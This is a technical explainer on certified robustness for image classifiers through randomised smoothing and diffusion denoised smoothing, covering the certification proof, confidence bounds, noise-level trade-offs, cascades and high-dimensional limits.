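$$\frac{\text{density around }x+\delta}{\text{density around }x}=\exp\!\Big(\frac{\delta\cdot(z-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

Where this ratio is small, a point adds a lot to the share around $x$ and little to the share around $x+\delta$. The worst-case classifier therefore assigns $c_A$ to the points with the smallest ratios first, until their probability around $x$ adds up to $p_A$. Any other classifier with the same $p_A$ assigns $c_A to some points with higher ratios and a different class to some with lower ones. Swapping the classes of points with equal probability around $x$ would leave the share around $x$ unchanged and reduce the share around $x+\delta$. This argument is known as the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the best test for telling two distributions apart.

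The ratio depends on $z$ only through $\delta\cdot(z-x)$, which measures how far $z$ lies from $x$ in the direction of the perturbation. All points below a given ratio therefore lie on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. That region is a half-space, and it reduces a problem with thousands of dimensions to a problem with one. The boundary lies $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ standard deviations from $x$. Shifting the cloud by $\delta$ brings its centre $\|\delta\|/\sigma$ standard deviations closer to the boundary, so the share of $c_A$ falls at worst to

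$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\Big).$$

By the same reasoning, the share of any other label can rise to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\|\delta\|/\sigma)$. $R$ is the length of $\delta$ at which the two expressions are equal. In the example above, a perturbation of length 0.53 could at worst lower the winner's share from 80% to 41% and raise the runner-up's from 10% to 41%.

Cohen and colleagues also showed that $R$ is the largest radius that can be certified from the vote shares alone. For every perturbation longer than $R$, some classifier with the same shares changes its answer. For a linear classifier, whose boundary is flat, $R$ equals the distance to that boundary. A neural network has more irregular regions, so its true radius may be larger than the certified one. Lecuyer and colleagues had earlier certified the same kind of vote with inequalities from differential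 privacy, a theory for limiting what a computation reveals about its input, but their formula gives a much smaller radius.

### From noisy training to diffusion models

An off-the-shelf classifier makes a poor base classifier because it was not trained on images with this much noise. Its predictions vary across noisy copies of the same image, so $p_A$ is low. Cohen and colleagues solved this by training the classifier on noisy images, which requires a new classifier for every noise level.

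Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, put a trained denoiser in front of a fixed classifier and used the two together as the base classifier. With a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the denoiser raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 4% to 33%, compared with 52% for a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images. They also applied the method to four commercial image-recognition services, from Azure, Google, AWS and Clarifai, whose networks they could query but not inspect.

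In this design, the denoiser has to remove only the Gaussian noise that the defender added, whereas DiffPure's is meant to remove the adversarial perturbation too. The theorem covers the perturbation instead. This replaces an open problem in security with an ordinary image-processing problem, in which the noise comes from a known distribution rather than from an attacker.

Salman and colleagues trained denoisers with two objectives, the first being the usual squared error between the denoised image and the clean one. The second, which they call the stability objective, penalises the denoiser when the classifier labels the two images differently. On CIFAR-10, when they had full access to the classifier, the stability objective gave higher certified accuracy. With either objective, they had to train a separate denoiser for every noise level.

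Models that learn the density of noisy images removed this restriction. *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (Saremi and Srivastava, 2020) trained a network to approximate the energy function of noisy images, which is their negative log density up to a constant, and used it for robust classification. The negative gradient of the energy is the score, which Tweedie's formula turns into an estimate of the clean image. *Provable Defense by Denoised Smoothing with Learned Score Function* (Lee, 2021) trained a single score network on many noise levels and used Tweedie's formula to denoise each image in one step.

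With the same ResNet-50, Lee reached 41% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5, eight points more than Salman and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, Lee's certified accuracy was one point higher than theirs at radius 0.5 but seven points lower at radius 1.5 (6% against 13%).

Diffusion denoised smoothing (DDS), by Carlini and colleagues, has the same structure. They suspect that Lee's gains were small because the diffusion models of the time were not good enough. DDS used a newer diffusion model, and also a much stronger classifier, and reached 71% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5. Carlini and colleagues did not train either network for this method, which they describe as needing no new technical ideas.

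### The algorithm, line by line

DDS processes each noisy copy as follows:

1. Add noise: draw $\epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$ and form $x+\sigma\epsilon$.
2. Find the timestep $t^*$ at which $(1-\alpha_{t^*})/\alpha_{t^*}=\sigma^2$.
3. Rescale: $x_{t^*}=\sqrt{\alpha_{t^*}}\,(x+\sigma\epsilon)$.
4. Denoise once: compute the one-shot estimate $\hat x$ from $x_{t^*}$ with a single network evaluation.
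5. Classify $\hat x$ with the ordinary classifier and record the label.

The defender repeats this with fresh noise, usually 10,000 or 100,000 times, and takes the label with the most votes. The timestep depends only on the noise level, so the defender can find it once and use it for every image.

Steps 2 and 3 convert the noisy image into the form used to train the diffusion model. Randomised smoothing adds noise of size $\sigma$ to the unscaled image, giving $x+\sigma\epsilon$. A diffusion model is trained on $\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, in which the image is scaled down. Multiplying $x+\sigma\epsilon$ by $\sqrt{\alpha_{t^*}}$ scales the image correctly and gives the noise a size of $\sqrt{\alpha_{t^*}}\,\sigma$, which equals $\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t^*}}$ at the timestep $t^*$ chosen in step 2. The result has the same distribution as the diffusion model's training inputs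 at that timestep.

The ratio $(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t$ rises steadily with $t$, so only one timestep matches $\sigma^2$. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) finds it by moving forward from step 0 until the ratio reaches $\sigma^2$. Some noise schedules also allow a closed-form solution.

### Two pixel scales

Published noise levels and radii refer to pixels between 0 and 1, while the diffusion models in DDS take pixels between −1 and 1, which doubles the size of the noise. In terms of the published noise level $\sigma$, the matching condition becomes

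$$\frac{1-\alpha_{t^*}}{\alpha_{t^*}}=(2\sigma)^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha_{t^*}=\frac{1}{1+4\sigma^2}.$$

This gives round values for the three usual noise levels. The last column shows the nearest step on the 1,000-step schedule of Ho and colleagues:

| Noise level, pixels 0 to 1 | Noise level, pixels −1 to 1 | $\alpha_{t^*}$ | Approximate step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 145 |
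| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 259 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 397 |

Other schedules reach the same $\alpha$ at different steps, so a step number doesn't determine the noise level unless the schedule is also given. Even the lowest setting here adds more noise than DiffPure does on CIFAR-10 (0.17).

Carlini and colleagues write the matching condition with a plain $\sigma$ on the model's scale and halve the certified radius at the end, which is equivalent. If an implementer confuses the scales and uses 0.25 instead of 0.5 in the timestep search, the diffusion model removes too little noise and accuracy drops, but the certificates stay valid. If they forget to halve a radius calculated on the model's scale, every radius in the results is twice as large as the proof allows, and the error can't be detected from clean accuracy.

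### The certification run

The defender cannot calculate $p_A$ exactly when $f$ contains a neural network, so they estimate it from a sample. DDS uses the procedure designed by Cohen and colleagues. The base classifier first labels a small batch of noisy copies, normally 100, and the most frequent label becomes the candidate. The classifier then labels a much larger batch of $n$ fresh copies, and the defender counts the votes $k$ for the candidate. The example command for CIFAR-10 in the published DDS code, ethz-privsec's *diffusion denoised smoothing*, uses batches of 100 and 100,000 copies.

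The batches have to be separate because the statistical bound in the next step applies to a label chosen in advance. If the same votes were used to choose the label and measure its share, labels that got extra votes by chance would be chosen more often, and their measured shares would tend to be too high. Choosing the wrong label from the small batch does little harm, because that label will probably not win a majority in the large batch.

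The bound is the one Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For a failure probability $\eta$, normally 0.001, $p_A$ is the solution of

$$\mathbb P\big[\mathrm{Binomial}(n,p_A)\ge k\big]=\eta .$$

If the candidate's true share were lower than this $p_A$, the chance of seeing $k$ or more votes would be below $\eta$. The procedure then sets $p_B=1-p_A$, the worst case in which a single rival gets all the remaining votes, and the radius simplifies to $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If $p_A$ is not above one half, the procedure abstains, and the image counts as a failure in certified accuracy.

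For example, if 9,900 of an image's 10,000 draws at noise level 0.5 go to the candidate class, the observed share is 0.99, but the lower bound with $\eta=0.001$ is about 0.9865. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9865)$ is about 2.21, the certified radius is about 1.1. If the true share were known to be exactly 0.99, the radius would be 1.16. Ten times as many draws with the same observed share would add only about 0.04 to the radius, so extra draws help little for an image like this.

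Setting $p_B=1-p_A$ reduces the certified radius more when the votes are split among several classes. If the winner has 60% and no rival has more than 5%, the full theorem gives a radius of $0.95\sigma$, while the simplified formula gives $0.25\sigma$. If the winner has 40% and the runner-up 10%, the theorem gives a positive radius, but the procedure abstains.

The failure probability applies to each image separately. Over the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, a value of 0.001 allows about ten false certificates on average. This is 0.1 percentage points, which is small compared with the differences between published methods.

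A user who wants only a label can use fewer draws. The system compares the two most frequent labels and abstains if the lead could plausibly be chance. On ordinary ImageNet photographs at noise level 0.25, Cohen and colleagues saw abstentions on 12% of images with 100 draws, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can cause many more abstentions, because just inside the certified radius the winner may be only slightly ahead, and a finite number of draws will often be too few to confirm its lead. Except with the small failure probability, the certificate rules out a switch to another label, but it does not rule out abstention. Requiring the winner to keep a margin avoids this problem but shrinks the radius. For the image above, a guarantee that the winner keeps at least 60% of the votes holds up to a radius of about 0.98 instead of 1.1.

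### How the number of draws caps the radius

Even if all $n$ votes agree, the defender cannot conclude that $p_A$ is 1. The bound for a unanimous vote is $\eta^{1/n}$, so no image can get a radius above

$$R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\eta^{1/n}\big).$$

With $\eta=0.001$, this gives the following limits:

| Draws | Largest radius | at $\sigma=0.25$ | at $\sigma=0.5$ | at $\sigma=1.0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
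| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 1.09 | 2.17 | 4.35 |

Each tenfold increase in draws adds less to the certifiable radius than the one before. Cohen and colleagues say a radius of $4\sigma$ requires roughly 100,000 draws, but the formula gives about 218,000.

The cap explains why certified accuracy drops abruptly to zero in nearly every published table. At noise level 0.25, DDS certifies 45.3% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.75 but none at radius 1.0, because 100,000 draws at that noise level cannot certify any image at a radius that large.

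The cap can also be used to check which pixel scale a paper uses. If DDS's published noise level of 0.25 referred to pixels between −1 and 1, the largest possible radius after halving would be 0.48, and a certified accuracy of 45.3% at 0.75 would be impossible. The published noise levels must therefore refer to pixels between 0 and 1. Readers can run the same check on other tables using the noise level, the number of draws and the largest radius with a non-zero entry.

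### Why the denoiser can be bad

The proof treats the denoiser and the classifier as one function $f$, which can be any function, even a random one. Let $h(z)$ be the probability, over the purifier's random choices, that $f$ returns $c_A$ on the noisy image $z$. A point $z$ can then belong partly to $c_A$, but the worst case is still to assign $c_A to the points with the smallest density ratios first, so the radius does not change. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) likewise notes that the certificate remains valid with a denoiser in front of the classifier.

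A poor denoiser therefore produces small radii and abstentions, but not false certificates. The theorems behind DiffPure and ADBM are weaker in this respect, because DiffPure's requires a limit on the size of the score and ADBM's requires a small training loss to give a useful bound.

A certificate can be valid even if the denoiser is useless. If a denoiser turned every input into the same grey square, the classifier would always return the same label, the vote would be unanimous, and every image would get the largest radius that the number of draws allows. These certificates would all be true, because no perturbation could change the label, but on CIFAR-10 the label would be wrong for nine images in ten. The quality of the denoiser matters only because certified accuracy requires the certified label to be correct.

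### The one structural condition

The proof does need the noisy copy to be the only route from the input to the label. In symbols, the base classifier must have the form

$$f(x+\sigma\epsilon,\;U),$$

where $U$ stands for any further randomness and is independent of both $x$ and $\epsilon$. Independence from $\epsilon$ is easy to overlook. A purifier that received the noise itself could subtract it and recover $x$ exactly, and the smoothed classifier would then be the undefended one.

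A system that meets this condition can process the noisy image in almost any way. It may clip or resize the image, run a thousand random reverse steps, or purify several times and take a vote over the results. Zhang and colleagues add a second round of noise after purification and average the classifier's confidence over the resulting copies. All of this is post-processing, so the original radius formula still applies, with $\sigma$ taken from the first round of noise. DiffPure and ADBM also meet the condition, since both add noise to the image once and then work only from the noisy version.

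The condition rules out any use of the clean input $x$ beyond adding noise to it. For instance, a system may not choose the noise level by inspecting $x$, or fall back on the unpurified image when the purified one looks odd. Guided purifiers break the condition by design. Suppose the guidance is so strong that the purifier always returns $x$. Every run then gives the same label, and at noise level 0.5 with 100,000 draws the formula gives a radius of 1.91. But the system is equivalent to the undefended classifier, which a much smaller perturbation can fool. Weaker guidance makes the error smaller and harder to notice, but the formula remains unjustified. The same objection applies to NADD, whose ring of target points is centred on the input.

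### Guidance through noisy copies

Guidance does not have to use the clean input. Wu, Ye and Gu (2022), in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification from Random Noise*, start from pure noise and steer each reverse step towards a fresh noisy copy of the input. Each copy hides the input to some extent, but independent noise averages out over many copies. Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, give the rule for combining them. A system that looks at the input $k$ times, with noise levels $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_k$, has the same guarantee as a system with a single look at noise level

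$$\sigma_{\text{total}}=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}\Big)^{-1/2}.$$

A hundred copies at noise level 0.5 therefore give as much information about the image as one copy at 0.05. Copies from near the end of the reverse process reduce the radius most, because they contain hardly any noise. At step 1 of Ho and colleagues' schedule the noise level is 0.005, and a single copy from that step limits the radius under this rule to about 0.02. A finer calculation that accounts for how weakly each copy affects the image could give a larger radius, but Wu and colleagues do not attempt one.

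Shpilevskiy and colleagues make that finer calculation part of the purifier. At each reverse step they mix a small fraction $s$ of the true input into the current estimate of the clean image:

$$\hat x\;\leftarrow\;(1-s)\,\hat x+s\,x .$$

The random noise added in the reverse step partly masks this contribution, so each step amounts to one noisy observation of the input, with more noise when $s$ is smaller. For each pixel, the algorithm adds up $1/\sigma_i^2$ over the steps and stops the guidance before the total exceeds $1/\sigma^2$. After that, the purifier has no access to the input. The usual radius formula then holds for the whole process with noise level $\sigma$.

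Guidance has brought only a small benefit so far. On 250 ImageNet images at noise level 1.5, the guided purifier with five internal votes classified 46.8% correctly without abstaining, compared with 38.4% for DDS. DensePure, an unguided purifier that also takes many steps and five votes, reached 45.6%, which is only three images fewer than the guided purifier. Most of the improvement over DDS therefore seems to come from the steps and the votes. At noise level 1.0, DDS did best of the three, with 62.0%. Shpilevskiy and colleagues report certified accuracy only at radius zero, so the guided purifier's performance at larger radii is unknown.

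### A certification claim, checked

Wu and colleagues report results for two different systems. Their guided purifier has a robust accuracy of 89.62%, measured under attacks that did not account for the purifier. Their certificates, which beat plain randomised smoothing by about five points, are for an unguided purifier. They leave certifying the guided one to future work.

The unguided version satisfies the structural condition because it adds noise once, and the reverse process and the classifier use only the noisy result. Wu and colleagues justify the certificate with the same post-processing argument, and this part of their reasoning is sound.

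Their radius formula is less reliable because it uses $\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$ as the noise level, without dividing by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ to account for the scaled-down pixel values. In their experiment $\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$ is 0.59, so the correct noise level is 0.73 on the diffusion model's pixel scale. If that scale runs from 0 to 1, the published radii are about a fifth too small, which is harmless.

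Wu and colleagues do not state the pixel scale, however, and the diffusion models in DDS take pixels from −1 to 1. If theirs did too, the noise level on the scale from 0 to 1 is only 0.37. They cannot have halved their radii to correct for this, because with 1,000 draws per image no halved radius could exceed 0.73, and they report a certified accuracy of 24% at radius 1.0. Every published radius would then be about 1.6 times too large, and their 44% at radius 0.5 would be 44% at 0.31. Plain randomised smoothing reached 57% at radius 0.25 and 40% at 0.5 in the same table, which suggests roughly 50% at 0.31, so their method would have a lower certified accuracy than plain smoothing, not the higher one reported.

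## Choosing the noise level

A higher noise level σ allows larger certified radii but makes the images harder to classify. Carlini and colleagues measured DDS at three noise levels on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with 10,000 draws each:

| Noise level (ImageNet) | Clean | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0 | 0 |
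| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

Raising the noise level σ from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers clean accuracy by 5.7 points and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by 3.3 points, but extends the certificates to radius 1.5. Raising σ to 1.0 lowers clean accuracy by another 17.1 points. With 10,000 draws, the certified radius cannot exceed 3.2σ, so only σ = 1.0 gives any certificates at radius 2 or 3.

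On CIFAR-10 accuracy falls faster. These are the results for DDS with a Wide-ResNet classifier that saw only CIFAR-10 in training:

| Noise level (CIFAR-10) | Clean | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 83.8% | 70.6% | 55.7% | 40.0% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 65.8% | 54.7% | 43.7% | 34.2% | 26.1% |
| 1.0 | 33.2% | 28.0% | 22.8% | 18.0% | 13.6% |

The stronger vision transformer (ViT), which produced the headline results, has clean accuracy of 88.1%, 77.0% and 49.5% at the three noise levels. For the Wide-ResNet, a noise level of 1.0 is worse than 0.5 at every radius in the table, so it could be worth using only at larger radii. Newer certification methods have not removed the trade-off. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), which cuts the time per certificate, reports it on both datasets.

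### Why more noise costs accuracy

A certificate at radius $r$ requires the correct label to win at least a share $\Phi(r/\sigma)$ of the votes. For a radius of 0.5, that share is 97.7% at noise level 0.25, 84.1% at 0.5 and 69.1% at 1.0. More noise lowers the requirement, but the correct label's share of the votes falls faster, so the percentage of ImageNet photographs that meet the requirement drops from 71.1% to 67.8% and then to 50.0%.

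A better denoiser can slow this down, but only up to a limit. Imagine an ideal classifier that knows the exact distribution of images and labels. Shown one noisy image $z=x+\sigma\epsilon$, it names the most probable class, and its accuracy is

$$A(\sigma)=\mathbb E_z\Big[\max_c \mathbb P(c\mid z)\Big].$$

In a real system, the denoiser and classifier see only $z$, so their average accuracy on single noisy copies cannot exceed $A(\sigma)$, however good the denoiser is. $A(\sigma)$ also cannot rise with $\sigma$, because anyone with the less noisy image can add noise to it to get the noisier one.

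This limits certified accuracy too. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the system labels a noisy copy of $x$ correctly. Its average over all images is at most $A(\sigma)$. If a share $C$ of the images have a correct certificate at radius $r$, each of them has $p(x)\ge\Phi(r/\sigma)$, so the average is at least $C\,\Phi(r/\sigma)$. Therefore, leaving aside the small failure probability of the certificates,

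$$C\le\frac{A(\sigma)}{\Phi(r/\sigma)} .$$

Nobody knows $A(\sigma)$ for photographs, but the inequality also holds if a system's own average accuracy replaces it. The Wide-ResNet system classified 35.8% of single noisy copies correctly at noise level 1.0, which limits its certified accuracy at radius 1.0 to 43%. Its actual certified accuracy was 13.6%, so the bound is loose. The bound would be exact only if every image either just met the vote requirement or never got the right label.

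Noise does not reduce the certified radius when there are only two images to tell apart. If they lie a distance $D$ apart, the ideal classifier puts its boundary halfway between them and is right with probability $\Phi(D/2\sigma)$, which gives a certified radius of $D/2$ at every noise level $\sigma$. Noise reduces the radius when an image has neighbours from other classes in many directions.

*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) analyses an extreme case in which one class fills a ball and another surrounds it. In 30 dimensions, the certified radius at the centre drops to zero at a noise level of 0.184. Noise at that level has a typical length of $0.184\sqrt{30}$, or about 1. This is consistent with a ball of radius 1, since about half of the noisy copies would then land outside it, even though the nearest point of the other class is one unit from the centre.

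Raising the noise level reduces accuracy more for some classes than for others. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) reports that, for smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with noise, the standard deviation of accuracy across classes rose from 7.6 points at noise level 0.12 to 12.2 points at 0.5. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023) found that ships tolerate much more noise than other classes, and suggests that the sea around them may be the reason. A defender who looks only at average accuracy could miss that the classifier has become nearly unusable on one class.

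### Invented content at high noise

DDS loses its lead over other methods as the noise grows. At radius 3 on ImageNet, it certifies 13.1% of images, while the best classifier trained on noisy images in the same comparison certifies 23.4%. Carlini and colleagues suspect that diffusion models "hallucinate" when an image is extremely noisy. The model has learned to produce plausible pictures, so where noise hides the original content, it may fill in features of another class. The final label is then wrong even if the classifier labels the denoised image correctly.

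They support this with example pictures at noise level 1.0. The full reverse process turned some noisy photographs into sharp pictures of something else, while the one-shot estimates were blurry but mostly faithful. Shpilevskiy and colleagues also say that extra detail risks departing from the original.

Jeong and Shin sorted the errors of DDS on CIFAR-10 at noise level 1.0 by whether any label won a majority of the votes. No label did for 43.8% of the test images, and a wrong label did for 7.6%. A denoiser that consistently generates features of the same wrong class can therefore explain only a small part of the errors. It may also generate features of a different class on each draw, which would scatter the votes, but then the system abstains instead of certifying a wrong label.

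### Published rows and deployable systems

The headline ImageNet results for DDS are 71.1% at radius 0.5, using noise level 0.25; 54.3% and 38.1% at radii 1.0 and 1.5, using noise level 0.5; and 29.5% and 13.1% at radii 2.0 and 3.0, using noise level 1.0. No single system has all of these results, because Carlini and colleagues chose the best noise level separately for each radius, as they did for the earlier methods in their comparison. They printed the clean accuracy next to each entry, so a careful reader can tell that the systems differ.

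Jeong and Shin object that no actual classifier has a curve put together this way. The entry at a given radius is still fair for someone who needs only that radius, because they can deploy the system that produced it. The row is misleading for anyone who also cares about other radii or clean accuracy.

Suppose a photo service has to fix one noise level for 1,000 pictures like those in ImageNet. It would like certificates at radius 0.5 for most of them and at radius 2 for as many as possible. The published row suggests 711 and 295, but the real options are these:

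| Noise level | Correct without attack | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 828 | 711 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 771 | 678 | 543 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 600 | 500 | 420 | 295 |

The service has to give up 228 correct labels on ordinary pictures and 211 certificates at radius 0.5 to get the 295 certificates at radius 2. Unless it has a specific reason to expect attacks that large, a noise level of 0.5 looks like the better choice. The service then loses 57 correct labels compared with a noise level of 0.25 and can certify more than half of the pictures at radius 1.0. A noise level of 0.5 is harder to recommend on CIFAR-10, where, with the ViT, it lowers clean accuracy by 11.1 points and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by 9.6 points.

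### Several noise levels in one system

Jeong and Shin's cascaded smoothing combines several noise levels in one classifier. It starts at the highest level and returns a label if that label gets more than half of the votes. Otherwise it moves to the next lower level, and it abstains if no level produces a majority. One diffusion model can denoise at every level.

The usual radius formula is not enough here, because a perturbation could make the cascade stop at a different level. Suppose it stops at level $\sigma_k$ with label $\hat y$. Let $\underline p$ be a lower bound on the share of $\hat y$ at that level, and $\overline p_{k',y}$ an upper bound on the share of a rival label $y$ at a higher level $\sigma_{k'}$. The certified radius is

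$$R=\min\Big\{\sigma_k\Phi^{-1}(\underline p),\;\min_{k'>k,\;y\ne\hat y}\sigma_{k'}\Phi^{-1}(1-\overline p_{k',y})\Big\}.$$

Inside this radius, $\hat y$ keeps its majority at level $\sigma_k$ and no other label gains one at a higher level. If $\hat y$ gains a majority at a higher level, the answer stays the same. The proof uses the fact that a perturbation $\delta$ can change $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ by at most $\|\delta\|$, where $p$ is any label's share. The system estimates shares at several levels, so it divides the permitted failure probability among them.

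For example, suppose an image gets no majority at noise levels 1.0 and 0.5. The strongest rival to the correct label has at most 40% at 1.0 and at most 30% at 0.5, and the correct label has at least 95% at 0.25. The three terms are then 0.25, 0.26 and 0.41, so the certified radius is the smallest, 0.25. Using noise level 0.25 alone would have given a radius of 0.41.

Jeong and Shin's ImageNet results, with 10,000 draws per level, are as follows:

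| System (ImageNet) | Clean | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 only | 78.8% | 61.4% | – | – | – |
| 0.5 only | 65.8% | 52.2% | 38.6% | 23.6% | – |
| 1.0 only | 30.6% | 25.8% | 20.6% | 17.0% | 12.6% |
| Cascade of 0.25 and 0.5 | 75.0% | 52.6% | 39.0% | 22.8% | – |
| Cascade of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 69.0% | 42.4% | 26.6% | 19.0% | 14.6% |

The three-level cascade has more than double the clean accuracy of noise level 1.0 alone, but its certified accuracy at radius 1.0 is 12 points lower than that of noise level 0.5. The two-level cascade is more convincing because its clean accuracy is 9.2 points higher than that of noise level 0.5 alone, and its certified accuracy is within a point of that level's at every radius.

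The baseline at noise level 1.0 is also weak, with 30.6% clean accuracy. Carlini and colleagues reached 60.0% at that level with a larger classifier, so a cascade built on their system would have less room for improvement.

On CIFAR-10, cascading reduced errors without a majority from 43.8% to 5.0% but increased errors with a majority for the wrong label from 7.6% to 14.5%, because every extra level is another chance for a wrong majority. Jeong and Shin fine-tune the diffusion model to reduce these confident errors, which raises the three-level system's clean accuracy on ImageNet to 72.5%. A stricter majority threshold of 60% also raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 81.1% to 83.9%, but lowered certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 21.7% to 16.9%. Many images stop at the first level, so a three-level cascade took only about 1.5 times as long as ordinary smoothing on the CIFAR-10 test set.

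### A different noise level for each image

The cascade stops at the highest noise level with a majority, which is often not the level with the largest radius. An image with 55% of the votes at noise level 1.0 gets a radius of at most 0.13, but the same image might have 99.9% at noise level 0.25, which would give a radius of 0.77. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) make this criticism in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* and show that the best noise level for DDS varies widely between CIFAR-10 images.

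Súkeník and colleagues showed that the standard formula does not give valid certificates when the best noise level is chosen separately for each input, as several groups had done. The standard proof compares two Gaussian distributions of the same width. If the noise level depends on the input, an attacker who changes the image may also change the width. When the widths differ, the worst-case region is a ball or the outside of one instead of a half-space.

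In high dimension, a small change in $\sigma$ makes a large difference because the length of Gaussian noise is almost constant. On CIFAR-10, the length is close to $\sigma\sqrt{3072}$, with a standard deviation of about 1.3% of that value. A 5% change in $\sigma$ shifts the length by almost four standard deviations, and a worst-case classifier could change its prediction based on the length alone.

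Súkeník and colleagues calculated how far the noise level can fall from one input to another before certification becomes impossible, even if the inputs are identical. When the winning label has 99.9% of the votes, the lower level must be at least 95.3% of the higher one on CIFAR-10, and 99.4% on ImageNet. They also built a valid method that varies the noise level very slowly from one image to the next. It certified somewhat larger radii at low noise levels but did not improve clean accuracy, and its calculations were too numerically unstable for ImageNet.

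Sun and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping σ constant around each input. Their system runs two smoothed classifiers. The first chooses a noise level from a short list and certifies that this choice stays the same within a radius $R_\sigma$. The second classifies the image at that level and certifies its label within a radius $R_c$. Every perturbed image within the smaller of the two radii gets the same noise level, so the standard proof applies and the final radius is $\min(R_\sigma,R_c)$. Each certificate gets half of the permitted failure probability.

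A system may inspect the input to choose σ, provided it also certifies that choice. The classifier that chooses σ has to work at a noise level at least as high as any of the candidate levels, because otherwise the largest radius it can certify could limit the final radius. It must therefore make a stable decision from very noisy images, and where it cannot, the certified radius is small even if the label prediction is robust.

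Sun and colleagues use DDS for both parts and report about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing. On CIFAR-10, their relative improvements over earlier input-dependent methods are 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. On ImageNet, they are 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. A relative gain of 20% would raise certified accuracy from 30% to 36%. These comparisons suggest that the method is the best way so far to vary σ by image, but someone who needs only one radius would still need to compare it with the best fixed noise level.

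### What high dimension rules out

Several theorems show that smoothing gets worse as the number of pixel values $d$ grows, but these limits depend on the norm. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) remarks that such results make the method look doomed for high-dimensional problems, which is too pessimistic for l2 certificates.

The l2 and l-infinity norms belong to a family, $\|\delta\|_p=(\sum_i|\delta_i|^p)^{1/p}$, with $p=2$ and $p=\infty$. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) gives the radius that Gaussian smoothing certifies for any $p\ge2$:

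$$r_p=\frac{\sigma}{2\,d^{\,1/2-1/p}}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

For $p=2$ the exponent of $d$ is zero, so the bound reduces to the usual formula. For $\ell_\infty$ the radius shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt d$, which is 55 on CIFAR-10 and 388 on ImageNet. The paper also proves that noise drawn independently for each pixel value from any distribution cannot improve on this dependence on $d$.

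*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) extends the argument to every noise distribution, but only for $p>2$. To guarantee a fixed $\ell_p$ radius for all base classifiers, the noise variance must grow at least as fast as $d^{1-2/p}$ in 99% of the pixel values. For $\ell_\infty$, the variance must grow at least in proportion to $d$, so the noise eventually hides the image.

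*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) shows that a method using only the probability of the correct label cannot certify useful accuracy at l2 radii that grow with the input dimension $d$, whatever the noise distribution. This result does not imply that the radius must shrink as $d$ grows.

For Gaussian noise, one upper bound on the certified l2 radius stays at about 5σ as the dimension $d$ grows, even though its formula includes a factor of $1/\sqrt d$. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites this bound from a theorem by Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues, which covers continuous noise distributions that are symmetric about the origin. The theorem limits the certified radius to $5/\sqrt d$ times the radius of a ball that contains roughly a share $p_A$ of the noise. For Gaussian noise, that ball has a radius of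 about $\sigma\sqrt d$, as Saremi and Srivastava also point out, so the factors of $\sqrt d$ cancel. A radius of 5σ is more than can be certified with 100,000 draws anyway.

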